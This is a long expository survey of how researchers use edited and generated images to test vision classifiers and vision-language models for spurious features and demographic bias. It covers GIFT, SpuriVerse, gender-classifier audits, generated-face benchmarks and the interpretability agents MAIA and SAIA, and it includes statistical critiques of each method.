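| Combination | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses + wrinkles on forehead + wrinkles around eyes | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| Glasses + wrinkles on forehead + receding hairline | 26.0% | 78.2% |
| Glasses + receding hairline | 24.6% | 61.4% |
| Glasses + wrinkles on forehead | 24.1% | 59.6% |
| Glasses + wrinkles around eyes | 21.7% | 60.4% |
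| Receding hairline + wrinkles on forehead | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Grey hair + wrinkles around eyes | 7.8% | 39.1% |

Every combination with glasses changed the decision at least 2.5 times as often as either combination without them. If these tests also used about 200 faces, the 16-point gap between the edit combining glasses and a hairline and the one combining forehead wrinkles and a hairline is far too large to be chance. Both edits alter two parts of the face, so the amount of repainting probably doesn't explain the gap either.

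Glasses also seem to have a larger effect when combined with other signs of age. The separate effects of glasses and a receding hairline add up to 17% of decisions changed, but when the editor applied both, 24.6% changed. For the two pairs without glasses, the combined effect was smaller than the sum. Glasses may push an already borderline face over the threshold, which would explain why they have little effect alone.

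Putting glasses on people doesn't make them older, so a changed answer means that the classifier is wrong about one of the two pictures. Zablocki and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate glasses with age from its training photographs, in which glasses and the label "old" often go together. The hypothesis about glasses survived, though the combinations supported it more strongly than its own score did. The hypothesis about hairlines remains open, because changing the hairline had only a small effect but it isn't clear how well the editor made that change.

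### A planted bias in a driving classifier

The next classifier predicted from a dashboard photograph whether a car could turn right. Zemni and colleagues (*OCTET*, 2023) deliberately biased it by labelling every training picture that showed a vehicle on the left as "cannot turn right". A vehicle on the left shouldn't normally prevent a right turn, so a good method should reveal this bias.

GIFT proposed 13 attributes for "cannot turn right". Ten had a DI below 1.5% and did not go on to editing. They included red traffic lights, a wet road, pedestrians and dense traffic in the middle lane. The other three were about traffic:

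| Attribute | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51% | 7.7% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45% | 10.3% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 27% | 14.0% |

Here the edits exactly reversed the order. Traffic close to the car had the highest correlation but the smallest effect. If the test used 200 photographs, as the face test did, chance could explain the difference between 45% and 51%, but the difference between 27% and 51% is much too large for that.

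The edits confirmed the planted bias, but it ranked second on both measures, so someone who looked only at the top result on either measure would have missed it. It stands out because vehicles in the left lane shouldn't matter, and a person has to supply that knowledge.

"Dense traffic" may also rank first because of the same bias. An editor that fills a street with cars will usually put some in the left lane, so the dense-traffic edit usually includes the left-lane edit. The dense-traffic edit also repaints more of the picture, which could change answers for unrelated reasons. A useful next test would add traffic everywhere except the left lane and use an equally large but irrelevant edit as a control.

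The bias is hard to guess without seeing the classifier's behaviour. When Zablocki and colleagues asked a language model to imagine what might be wrong with a right-turn classifier, it listed 15 possibilities, including rush hour, bad weather and sensor quality, but not vehicles in the left lane. In a user study that Zablocki (2025) summarises, none of 20 participants detected the bias without explanations, compared with 65% of another 20 who saw counterfactual images. The difference is clear (p ≈ 0.00001 by Fisher's exact test), but about a third of those who saw the images still missed the bias.

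### What ordinary captions missed

Zablocki and colleagues tested whether the change captions were necessary by replacing them with separate captions of each image. They gave the language model these captions in two groups, one per class, and asked it what distinguished the groups. Many systems produce caption-based hypotheses in a similar way.

With single-image captions, the true rule appeared among the proposals for only 4 of the 12 simple classifiers, the two that detected purple objects and the two that detected metal. The true rule appeared for those four and seven more with change captions. The exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.016 for this difference.

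Some of the wrong proposals seem to result from limited vocabulary. For a classifier that detected cyan objects, the language model suggested blue spheres and yellow or grey objects, perhaps because the captioning model rarely used the word "cyan". Editing couldn't have revealed the right attribute in these trials, since it tests only proposed attributes.

However, the two types of caption also came from different models. The change captions came from a model trained specifically on CLEVR scenes, and the ordinary ones came from Florence-2, a general-purpose model, so part of the drop from 11 to 4 may reflect the specialised training. The driving test is fairer in this respect because its change captions also came from a general-purpose model, Pixtral. In that test too, the ordinary captions failed to produce the left-lane hypothesis.

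From the ordinary captions, the language model also concluded that traffic was denser in the class "can turn right", the opposite of the hypothesis that GIFT confirmed. The study used the unsigned CaCE, so an edit that adds dense traffic would score the same 51% under either hypothesis. A tester who relied on that number alone would have confirmed a false claim, a mistake that reporting the sign prevents.

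### From 11,225 errors to 124

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* uses generated images to test vision-language models that answer questions about everyday pictures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted to collect errors caused by spurious features, which are things in a picture that often go with an answer but don't make it true. For example, a model might say it is raining because a person in the picture is holding an umbrella, even though the day is sunny.

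They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing tests and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o attributed its error to a spurious feature | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers accepted the explanation | 194 |
| The case passed a test on generated images | 124 |

GPT-4o received the picture, the question, its own answer and the correct answer, then named the two features most likely to have caused its error. The prompt stated that the most likely cause was a spurious correlation, which encourages the model to give an explanation even when there isn't a good one.

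Two members of the team reviewed a model's explanations of its own mistakes, corrected the named features where necessary and rejected 89% of the cases. They judged whether each explanation was plausible, so the 1,523 cases they rejected were not tested in an experiment.

For each of the 194 remaining cases, GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without it. Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description, and people checked that the images matched it. All 3,880 images together cost about $310.

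Three models then answered the original question for every image: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. Yang and colleagues kept a case if

max over the three models of [accuracy without the feature − accuracy with it] ≥ 30 percentage points

With ten images in each set, a gap of at least 30 points means that a model gave at least three more correct answers without the feature than with it. A hypothesis survived if one of the three models showed this gap, even if the other two showed no effect or did better with the feature.

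Most of the 124 surviving cases fall into two categories. In 37%, the model seems to have answered about the most eye-catching thing in the picture instead of what the question asked about. In 33%, objects that often appear together misled it, as when it answered that someone walking with ski poles was skiing.

### How often a case passes by chance

Ten images per set is a small sample, and each case has three chances to pass under the rule. We can calculate how often a feature with no effect would pass.

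Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, with or without the feature. Count its correct answers on the ten images without the feature and its wrong answers on the ten images with it. If the feature does nothing, each of the 20 images adds to this count with probability ½. A gap of at least three correct answers is the same as a count of at least 13, so

P(one model passes) = [C(20,13) + C(20,14) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 13.2%

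P(at least one of three passes) = 1 − (1 − 0.132)³ ≈ 34.5%

A harmless feature would therefore pass about a third of the time if the three models' errors were independent. The risk falls as the models get more accurate, because their scores vary less:

| Accuracy on both sets | One model passes | At least one of three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.2% | 34.5% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 8.7% |

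All three models are tested on the same images and probably make some of the same mistakes, so a harmless feature has fewer than three independent chances to pass by accident. But ten images from one description also resemble each other, which makes large accidental gaps more common. In the extreme case where a model gets all ten images in a set right or all ten wrong, a harmless feature would pass with that model 25% of the time.

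If none of the 194 features had any effect, about 67 would have passed at 50% accuracy. Instead, 124 passed, nearly nine standard deviations more, so many of them must involve a real difference between the two sets of images.

The same figures give a rough upper limit on the number of false confirmations. If every real effect passed and harmless features passed 34.5% of the time, about 107 of the 194 features would have to be harmless to leave 124 survivors. About 37 of those harmless features would have passed by luck, making up 30% of the final collection. At 80% accuracy, the number of false confirmations falls to about 19. If the test also missed some real effects, there would be fewer harmless features and fewer false confirmations.

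The review process could have raised the number somewhat. While refining the descriptions, the reviewers could see the models' answers on one image from each set and then change the wording. If someone kept rewording until a model got the image without the feature right and the image with it wrong, and both images stayed in the test, a harmless feature would pass with that model 24% of the time instead of 13%. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but hiding the answers would have prevented it.

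The test could be made stricter for little money. Requiring the 30-point gap in at least two of the three models would reduce the chance of a false pass from 34.5% to about 5%, but it would also exclude weaknesses that only one model has. Keeping the original rule but generating 40 images per set would reduce the chance of a false pass to about 1.5%, for roughly $1,240. Generating ten new images per set for only the 124 surviving hypotheses would cost about $200 and show how many pass again.

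### What the surviving cases can show

A real difference between the two sets could still come from a hidden change, like the missing food on the generated plates. Adding an umbrella to the description may also make the clouds darker. The reviewers checked for the requested features and the correct answer, but this wouldn't reveal every other change.

Yang and colleagues then tested 15 vision-language models on the surviving cases. On the original photographs, the best model got 35.0% right, worse than guessing (40.7%). On the generated images with the feature, the best score was 50.5%. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the models scored between 68% and 85%.

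They attribute the difficulty to the spurious features, but the random questions are about different pictures and may be easier. The natural comparison is with the generated images that lack the feature, but the study does not give accuracies for those. GPT-4o scored only 17% on the photographs partly because the collection consists of questions it had already got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max were also used to decide which cases to keep. The low scores of the other 12 models are more informative because those models were not used in the selection.

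An experiment with further training suggests that the generated images capture something about the real errors. After training on generated images from some of the cases, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35% to 78% on photographs from cases not used in training. However, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. It may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is always wrong in this collection but usually right elsewhere. That would improve its score on the photographs even if it hadn't learned to recognise any particular feature.

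All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual cases need retesting on current ones. There is little reason to assume that progress has eliminated the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models. Among those that differed only in size, the larger ones did 2.6% better on ImageNet on average, but 4.2% worse on the hardest group in a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings. *Causal-HalBench* also found that some newer models were much more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones, despite better scores on general tests.

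### The 70 rejected cases

The other 70 cases failed the test on generated images, but this doesn't show that the suspected features were harmless. With ten images per set, the test often misses effects that would matter in practice. If a feature lowers the accuracy of all three models from 80% to 60%, each model has about a 40% chance of showing a gap of at least 30 points, and about one such case in five would fail with all three. If the feature lowers accuracy only from 80% to 70%, nearly half would fail with all three.

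Some cases could hardly pass the test because the model already did poorly without the suspected feature. If it gets only two of the ten images right without the feature, its accuracy can't fall by 30 points. Such a question may be too hard for several reasons, and the suspected feature could still be one of them.

The generated scenes may also have been too simple. Even among the cases that passed, GPT-4o got 47% of the generated images with the feature right, compared with 17% of the original photographs. An umbrella might mislead a model in a crowded street where the sunlight is hard to see, but not in a picture of one person under a blue sky. If the reviewers named the umbrella when the real cause was a wet pavement, the test would correctly find no effect of umbrellas, but the model would still be relying on a spurious feature.

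To reject a feature with confidence, a tester would need enough images to rule out any effect large enough to matter. If a model has 80% accuracy, the tester would need about 200 images per set to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless feature lowers accuracy by less than 10 points. At Yang and colleagues' price, that would cost about $32 per case, or about $2,240 for all 70 cases. Editing the original photographs to remove the suspected feature would complement this test well, because it would keep the clutter that the generated scenes lack.

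## Face analysis, where experiments and observation disagreed

In GIFT's test of a classifier that labels faces "old", the attributes that correlated most with the classifier's output differed from those that changed it most when edited. The disagreement was sharper in studies of gender classifiers, which label a photographed face "male" or "female". Error rates on real photographs suggested that dark skin was a cause of errors, but experiments with altered and generated faces found that skin colour had little effect.

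### The 2017 audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assigned each person a skin type. The table shows each classifier's error rate.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
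|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper, so image quality might have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and poses. The classifiers still got 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women wrong. They got none of the lighter-skinned women wrong, but there were only about 27 of them.

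Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that dark skin might correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training data, and they did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors.

Hair length is one candidate. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, rebuilt the collection of portraits, labelled the women's hair by hand and tested a newer version of IBM's classifier:

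| Women | Share with short hair | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 72% | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned | 46% | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair went with more errors in both groups, and it was more common among the darker-skinned women. We can estimate how much of the gap this explains. The table implies an overall accuracy of about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair too, their accuracy would be

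0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% ≈ 84%

Hair length would then account for about 4 of the 15 points. This figure is rough because elsewhere Muthukumar and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 98.5% for lighter-skinned women, which doesn't fit the table. Still, most of the gap in IBM's classifier seems to have come from something other than hair length, which could be skin colour or anything else that differed between the two groups.

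### Recolouring skin in real photographs

Muthukumar and colleagues tested skin colour by changing it in the portraits. They separated each image into brightness and colour channels and found that light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. They then adjusted the skin's brightness in two ways. One method shifted it by a fixed amount. The other, optimal transport, changed the brightness values to match those of another person's skin and produced more realistic images.

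For 77% of the 212 darker-skinned women, lightening the skin in their images by optimal transport changed the classifier's score by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's label changed from male to female for nine women. Darkening the skin in images of the 296 lighter-skinned women by the same method produced two new errors.

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type has a minimal effect, but their results are also consistent with a small one. The classifier had misclassified about 37 of the darker-skinned women, and lightening corrected nine of these errors, about a quarter. If lightening caused no new errors, it would close about 4 points of the 16-point gap between the two groups of women. The average score also moved slightly towards "female", with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.071. In a later version, *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender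 Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar (2019) more cautiously calls the results "initial evidence" that skin type alone is not the driver.

Changing someone's hairstyle in a photograph was too difficult in 2018, so the researchers trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. The gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women was still 14 to 20 points. Hair is therefore not necessary for such a gap, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the original classifier relied on hair, because the new ones were trained without it.

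### Building matched faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated faces instead, which let them vary hair length as well as skin colour. They used StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The set of all possible lists is its latent space, and nearby points in it give similar faces. The method works as follows:

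1. Generate 5,000 random faces and have people rate each one for gender, skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes.
2. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the face's position in latent space.
3. Pick a random point and move it to where the models predict neutral values for gender, skin colour and hair length.
4. Take steps from there in the direction of each attribute, and generate a face at every combination of steps.

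The result is a transect, a grid of faces that should differ only in the chosen attributes. The main experiment used 1,000 transects of eight faces, covering light and dark skin, short and medium-length hair, and male and female appearance.

In step 2, the predicted score for attribute j at position z is

score_j(z) = n_j · z + b_j

where b_j is a constant and n_j is the direction in which the score rises fastest. These directions overlap. In StyleGAN2, moving towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so a test of hair length would have become partly a test of gender.

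Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected this with orthogonalization, which removes the overlap between directions. With two attributes and directions of length 1, the corrected direction for hair is

v_hair = n_hair − (n_hair · n_gender) n_gender

Moving along v_hair still changes the predicted hair length, but the predicted gender stays the same because v_hair · n_gender = 0. If the overlap n_hair · n_gender were 0.3, a step of length 2 along the original direction, n_hair, would move the gender score by 0.6, while a step along v_hair would not move it. With more attributes, the method removes the overlap with every other attribute's direction.

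In the published examples, orthogonalization stopped shorter hair from making faces more masculine. It can only hold an attribute constant if people have rated it, though, and it relies on the linear models being accurate. The generator still made mistakes, such as producing a face that was meant to be female but that raters saw as male.

### Human ratings as a correction

The researchers therefore had people rate all 8,000 transect faces as well. Five people judged each image for each of seven attributes and for how fake it looked. The 520,000 ratings, including those for the first 5,000 faces, cost about $6,200 and took about ten hours to collect.

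The ratings supplied the correct answers, since a generated face doesn't belong to a real person and has no gender beyond what people see in it. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used the ratings to discard faces that looked fake or whose gender, skin colour or hair length was ambiguous. This left 5,713 faces, or 5,335 without children and teenagers.

Finally, the ratings made it possible to adjust for changes that nobody had requested. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability p of an error from all the rated attributes at once:

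log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the face has a given feature, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the change in the log odds of an error when the feature is present and the others stay the same, so a β of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. If long-haired men in the transects tend to have beards, the regression can try to separate the effect of long hair from that of a beard. β measures a causal effect only if the formula fits, no important attribute is missing, and the regression leaves out anything that the attribute under study affects.

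### Two different answers

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and one on FairFace, a more balanced collection. Both did worst on darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits, as the commercial systems had.

On the transects, both models made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with shorter hair. Changing skin colour made no consistent difference among people of the same gender and hair length. In the regression, gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup all affected the error rate, but skin colour had a negligible effect.

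The researchers attribute the disagreement to the mix of hair lengths in the portraits. But they write that almost no lighter-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, whereas the earlier study by Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46%. The two teams must have defined short hair differently, so "the effect of short hair" may not mean the same thing in both studies.

Some of the gender effect may come from a poorly placed cut-off, the score at which the classifier switches from one label to the other. Balakrishnan and colleagues report more errors on women than on men at the standard cut-off of 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall.

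The finding about skin colour has a more serious weakness. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. The earrings could help a classifier recognise the face as female and so hide a harmful effect of dark skin. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. Removing the ambiguous faces may also have removed many that were difficult for the classifiers.

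Human ratings make this kind of problem straightforward to fix. Someone could rate the existing faces for earrings and rerun the regression, or add earrings to the attributes that orthogonalization keeps fixed.

### What the experiment overturned

The experiment is good evidence that dark skin was not the main reason these two classifiers failed on darker-skinned women in the portraits. The recolouring study supports the same conclusion for a 2018 version of IBM's classifier. Neither study tested the systems that Buolamwini and Gebru had audited in 2017. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained their own classifiers because companies can change a commercial system at any time, which would make the results impossible to reproduce.

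The unequal error rates are real whatever causes them. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 25% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. It will misclassify about 19% of a group in which 72% have short hair, and about 14% of a group in which 46% do. Skin colour has no causal effect here, but the classifier still serves one group worse, and knowing that hair length is the cause does not help the women it misclassifies.

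Results from the portraits support adding more darker-skinned women to the training data, while those from the transects support adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and teenagers. Adding only darker-skinned women with long hair would do little to reduce errors caused by short hair. But if facial structure also contributes, as Muthukumar and colleagues suspect, varying only the hairstyles would not be enough either.

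Skin colour is also a narrower attribute than race. Moving an image along the skin-colour direction may not change the shape of the nose or lips, so the experiment can't rule out errors related to those features.

### Face recognition

A face recognition model compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person. In the observational study *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), false matches were more common when facial skin appeared very dark or very bright in the images. Photographs of African Americans were darker on average than those of Caucasians, so poor exposure, which a photographer can correct, may explain part of the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

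Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, adapted the generated-face method to face recognition. They made six faces from each of 100 starting points, with one man and one woman of each apparent race (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied each face's pose, lighting, age and expression, which gave 10,200 images. They paired these images to form 12,000 pairs intended to show the same person and 36,000 intended to show different people of the same race and gender.

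Since these people don't exist, the researchers again had to rely on human judgement for the correct answers. Nine people rated each pair on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five and applied a cut-off. The study used 555,000 human annotations, of which 432,000 compared pairs and the rest described single images.

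All three academic recognition models had their lowest error rates on White faces. When pose changed, one model did much worse on Black women than on other groups. When age changed, all three did worst on Black men, but when lighting changed, accuracy was fairly similar across groups.

This does not contradict the negligible effect of skin colour in the 2020 experiment, because the task was different and the researchers here changed apparent race, which includes facial features as well as skin colour.

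The result depends on the generator drawing equally varied faces for each race. If its Black faces looked more alike, any recognition model would confuse them more often. The human ratings are some evidence against this, since people's judgements of the pairs did not differ significantly between groups. However, people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world.

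They also learned the directions in latent space from race and gender labels supplied by an existing classifier rather than by people. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this shortcut in 2020. Any correlations the classifier had learned could have influenced the faces, although people checked the finished images.

### When the experiment finds more than observation

Controlled faces can also reveal a pattern that real photographs don't show. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP using an expanded set of Liang and colleagues' faces in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. They scored how well each face matched phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", then subtracted the face's score for the same phrase without the adjective.

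Smiling changed these scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Researchers who ignore expression could therefore mistake a difference in how often people smile for a difference between demographic groups.

The generated faces showed distinctive patterns for Black women. For example, CLIP's association of their faces with warmth fell from youth to middle age and then rose again, whereas for White women it rose and then fell. Neither of two collections of real photographs clearly showed the pattern for Black women. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled expression, pose and lighting in the photographs hid it.

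That may be right, but random variation should mostly average out over the 38,744 photographs they used from one of the collections. The pattern could also come from how the generator ages Black women's faces. Ageing real portraits with a different editor would help decide between the two explanations.

### Edited faces and vision-language models

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, changed only the face in real photographs, keeping the clothes, pose and background. They took eight photographs for each of six occupations and used Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, covering five racial groups and two genders. The 480 test images excluded the unedited originals, so any traces of editing appear on both sides of every comparison.

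The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three tasks. In the first, the model saw two versions of a photograph and chose who probably earned more, who was better educated or whom it would rather approach for directions. Models usually picked the man for income and the woman for directions. They rarely picked Black women as the higher earners. In 79% of Gemini's pairings between groups, one group won more than 90% of the time.

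These results are hard to interpret because the model was instructed to approximate how people might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that can reproduce the stereotypes but would never act on them should give the same answers.

The salary task is closer to a real decision, but the evidence from it is weaker. The model played a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on a short biography and one of the edited portraits. Across all occupations, the test for an effect of race gave p < 0.001 for Llama 3.2, but 0.055 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for Gemini. None of the three showed a significant overall effect of gender. As with CaCE, opposite effects can cancel in these overall tests, and Gemini did show a clear effect of race for cooks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

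Chen and colleagues ran an unusually thorough set of controls:

- **Location of the edit.** The average pixel change was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it.
- **Requested attribute.** GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked.
- **Expression.** About 12% of the faces had a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph. Leaving these out hardly changed the pattern of choices about whom to approach.
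- **Order.** The models saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent answers. They discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.
- **Mismatch between face and body.** A woman's face on a photograph of a man might look odd. In a task where models estimated salary from a single image, the gap between men and women shrank only slightly, from 0.129 to 0.112, when the face matched the original gender.

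In the hardest test, the researchers remade 120 images with a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, and repeated the single-image questions about salary and education with three of the models. In five of the twelve comparisons, images from the two editors put the same group ahead in an occupation only half the time, which is no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the overall differences between the groups' answers stayed similar. But their measure of those differences, like the unsigned CaCE, tends to be above zero by chance. Each occupation also had only two source photographs in this check, so the disagreement may be partly noise. Making every version twice with the same editor would show how much of it is noise.

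## Automated systems that propose and test attributes

In GIFT and SpuriVerse, language models proposed attributes, but researchers fixed the sequence of tests in advance. An agent, here meaning a language model that writes and runs small programs and reads their output, can choose each test after seeing the result of the last one.

In the fly example, an agent might start with the photographs that get the highest "bee" scores and propose flowers as the cause. It would then write a program that generates images of flies on flowers and on leaves, sends both sets to the classifier and prints the scores. If the flies on leaves scored just as high, the agent might next test the framing by changing it with an image editor.

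### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an early agent of this kind. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to write Python programs that can call several tools. One tool retrieves the 15 ImageNet photographs that the tested model scores highest, and others generate images, edit them or return the model's scores. MAIA can also get descriptions of the images from a second copy of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments. This is meant to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read results as support for what one already believes.

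Rott Shaham and colleagues mostly used MAIA to describe what single units inside a network respond to. They also had it look for settings in which an ImageNet classifier gives the right class a low probability, but it found only broad categories of failure. MAIA's tools often limited its performance. The image editor, InstructPix2Pix, sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, so the researchers told MAIA to request replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals.

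One experiment checked MAIA's conclusions independently of its own tests. It used a classifier of four dog breeds, trained on pictures in which each breed usually had its own background. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's internal features and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. On pictures with the backgrounds switched, a new final layer using only those 22 features was 83.7% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier and 75.7% for a layer using 22 features chosen by a standard statistical method.

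MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (October 2026), a paper on labelling the concepts that a network has learned, includes a shortened version of MAIA's instructions for smaller models and makes the agent conclude after 25 rounds.

### SAIA's check on its own conclusion

MAIA stops when it is confident. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check at this point. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works as follows:

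1. The agent receives a model and a concept, such as a teddy bear detector, and experiments until it reaches a conclusion. In one example, it concluded that the detector prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
2. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should score low. All 20 ask for a teddy bear, but only the first ten include the attribute.
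3. A text-to-image model draws the images, and the detector scores them.
4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the agent stops. Otherwise it studies the images that scored unexpectedly and starts a new round of experiments.

In the teddy bear example, images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so the agent replaced "educational settings" with this narrower idea. Most runs end after two to four rounds. After ten rounds without a pass, SAIA returns the explanation that best matched the model's behaviour. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

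### 130 models with planted dependencies

To find out whether SAIA's conclusions are correct, Li and colleagues needed models whose dependencies they already knew. They built 130, each from two existing networks. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, produces a score for the object. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, then decides whether the attribute is present. If it is absent, the model reduces the score by a share α:

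score = O(image), if the attribute is present

score = (1 − α) · O(image), if it is absent

Here O(image) is Grounding DINO's score. The researchers used α = 0.9 for a strong dependency and α = 0.5 for a weaker one. FairFace, which classifies apparent age, gender and race, replaces SigLIP for attributes of people.

The benchmark has 18 categories of dependency, apparently counting each colour and setting separately: five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as a vase with flowers in it), and two categories each for gender and age. About 30 of the models reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron.

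The main measure is the predictiveness score. A language model uses the agent's explanation to produce ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. Each actual score counts as high or low depending on a threshold, and

predictiveness = (number of images that score as predicted) / 20

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives: a method that only describes the highest-scoring photographs, an agent like MAIA with the same tools and language model, and the best of ten such agents. SAIA's average score rose over the rounds and ended higher than the scores of all three, for both strong and weak dependencies. SAIA did less well on the models that reverse a stereotype.

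This comparison favours SAIA because its self-check closely resembles the final measure. SAIA keeps revising its explanation until it separates two sets of generated images, so it should do well when the researchers score it on two more such sets. The best-of-ten baseline is the fairest of the three because it also selects explanations by how predictive they are.

Picking the highest-scoring explanation also inflates its score. If an explanation has nothing to do with the model's behaviour and the images split at random into high and low scores, it will still predict at least 15 of the 20 images correctly about 2% of the time. The best of ten such explanations will do so about 19% of the time, so the final score should be computed on images that weren't used to pick the explanation.

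A second comparison avoids this problem by using the known answers. GPT-4 compared two explanations of a model's dependency, one from SAIA and one from a rival method, with the true description and picked the closer match. For strong dependencies, it chose SAIA's explanation 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival. The self-check seems to help, but GPT-4 still chose the rival's explanation in about four cases out of ten.

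### When two attributes matter

Li and colleagues built ten more models with two dependencies each. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, as in an image of a wooden bench on a beach. For the other five, either attribute was enough. The table shows how many dependencies each agent found.

| Type of model | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
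| Needs both attributes | MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Either attribute is enough | MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that needed both (80%), and in one of the five where either was enough (20%). With so few models, even the difference of four to none gives p ≈ 0.13 on the exact McNemar test.

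The self-check suits models that give high scores only when both attributes are present. If the agent has found only "wooden", it will predict high scores for wooden benches, but many will score low because they aren't on a beach. The agent can then infer that it has missed something.

When either of two attributes is enough to raise the score, an agent can easily accept an explanation that is incomplete. If it tests only whether the bench is wooden, wooden benches all score high and most others score low, as long as few of those are on a beach, so the agent has no reason to continue. SAIA concluded that this detector prefers "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which fits many wooden benches but names neither attribute. An agent testing the fly classifier could likewise stop after finding that flowers cause the error, even if close-up framing also causes it by itself.

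### Crosswalks, classrooms and real photographs

Li and colleagues then tried SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. According to SAIA, CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and scientists partly by traditional laboratories. YOLOv8 appeared to rely on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and to favour bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

The researchers checked these findings on real photographs selected for having or lacking the attribute. The table gives the average scores for each group.

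| Model and concept | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

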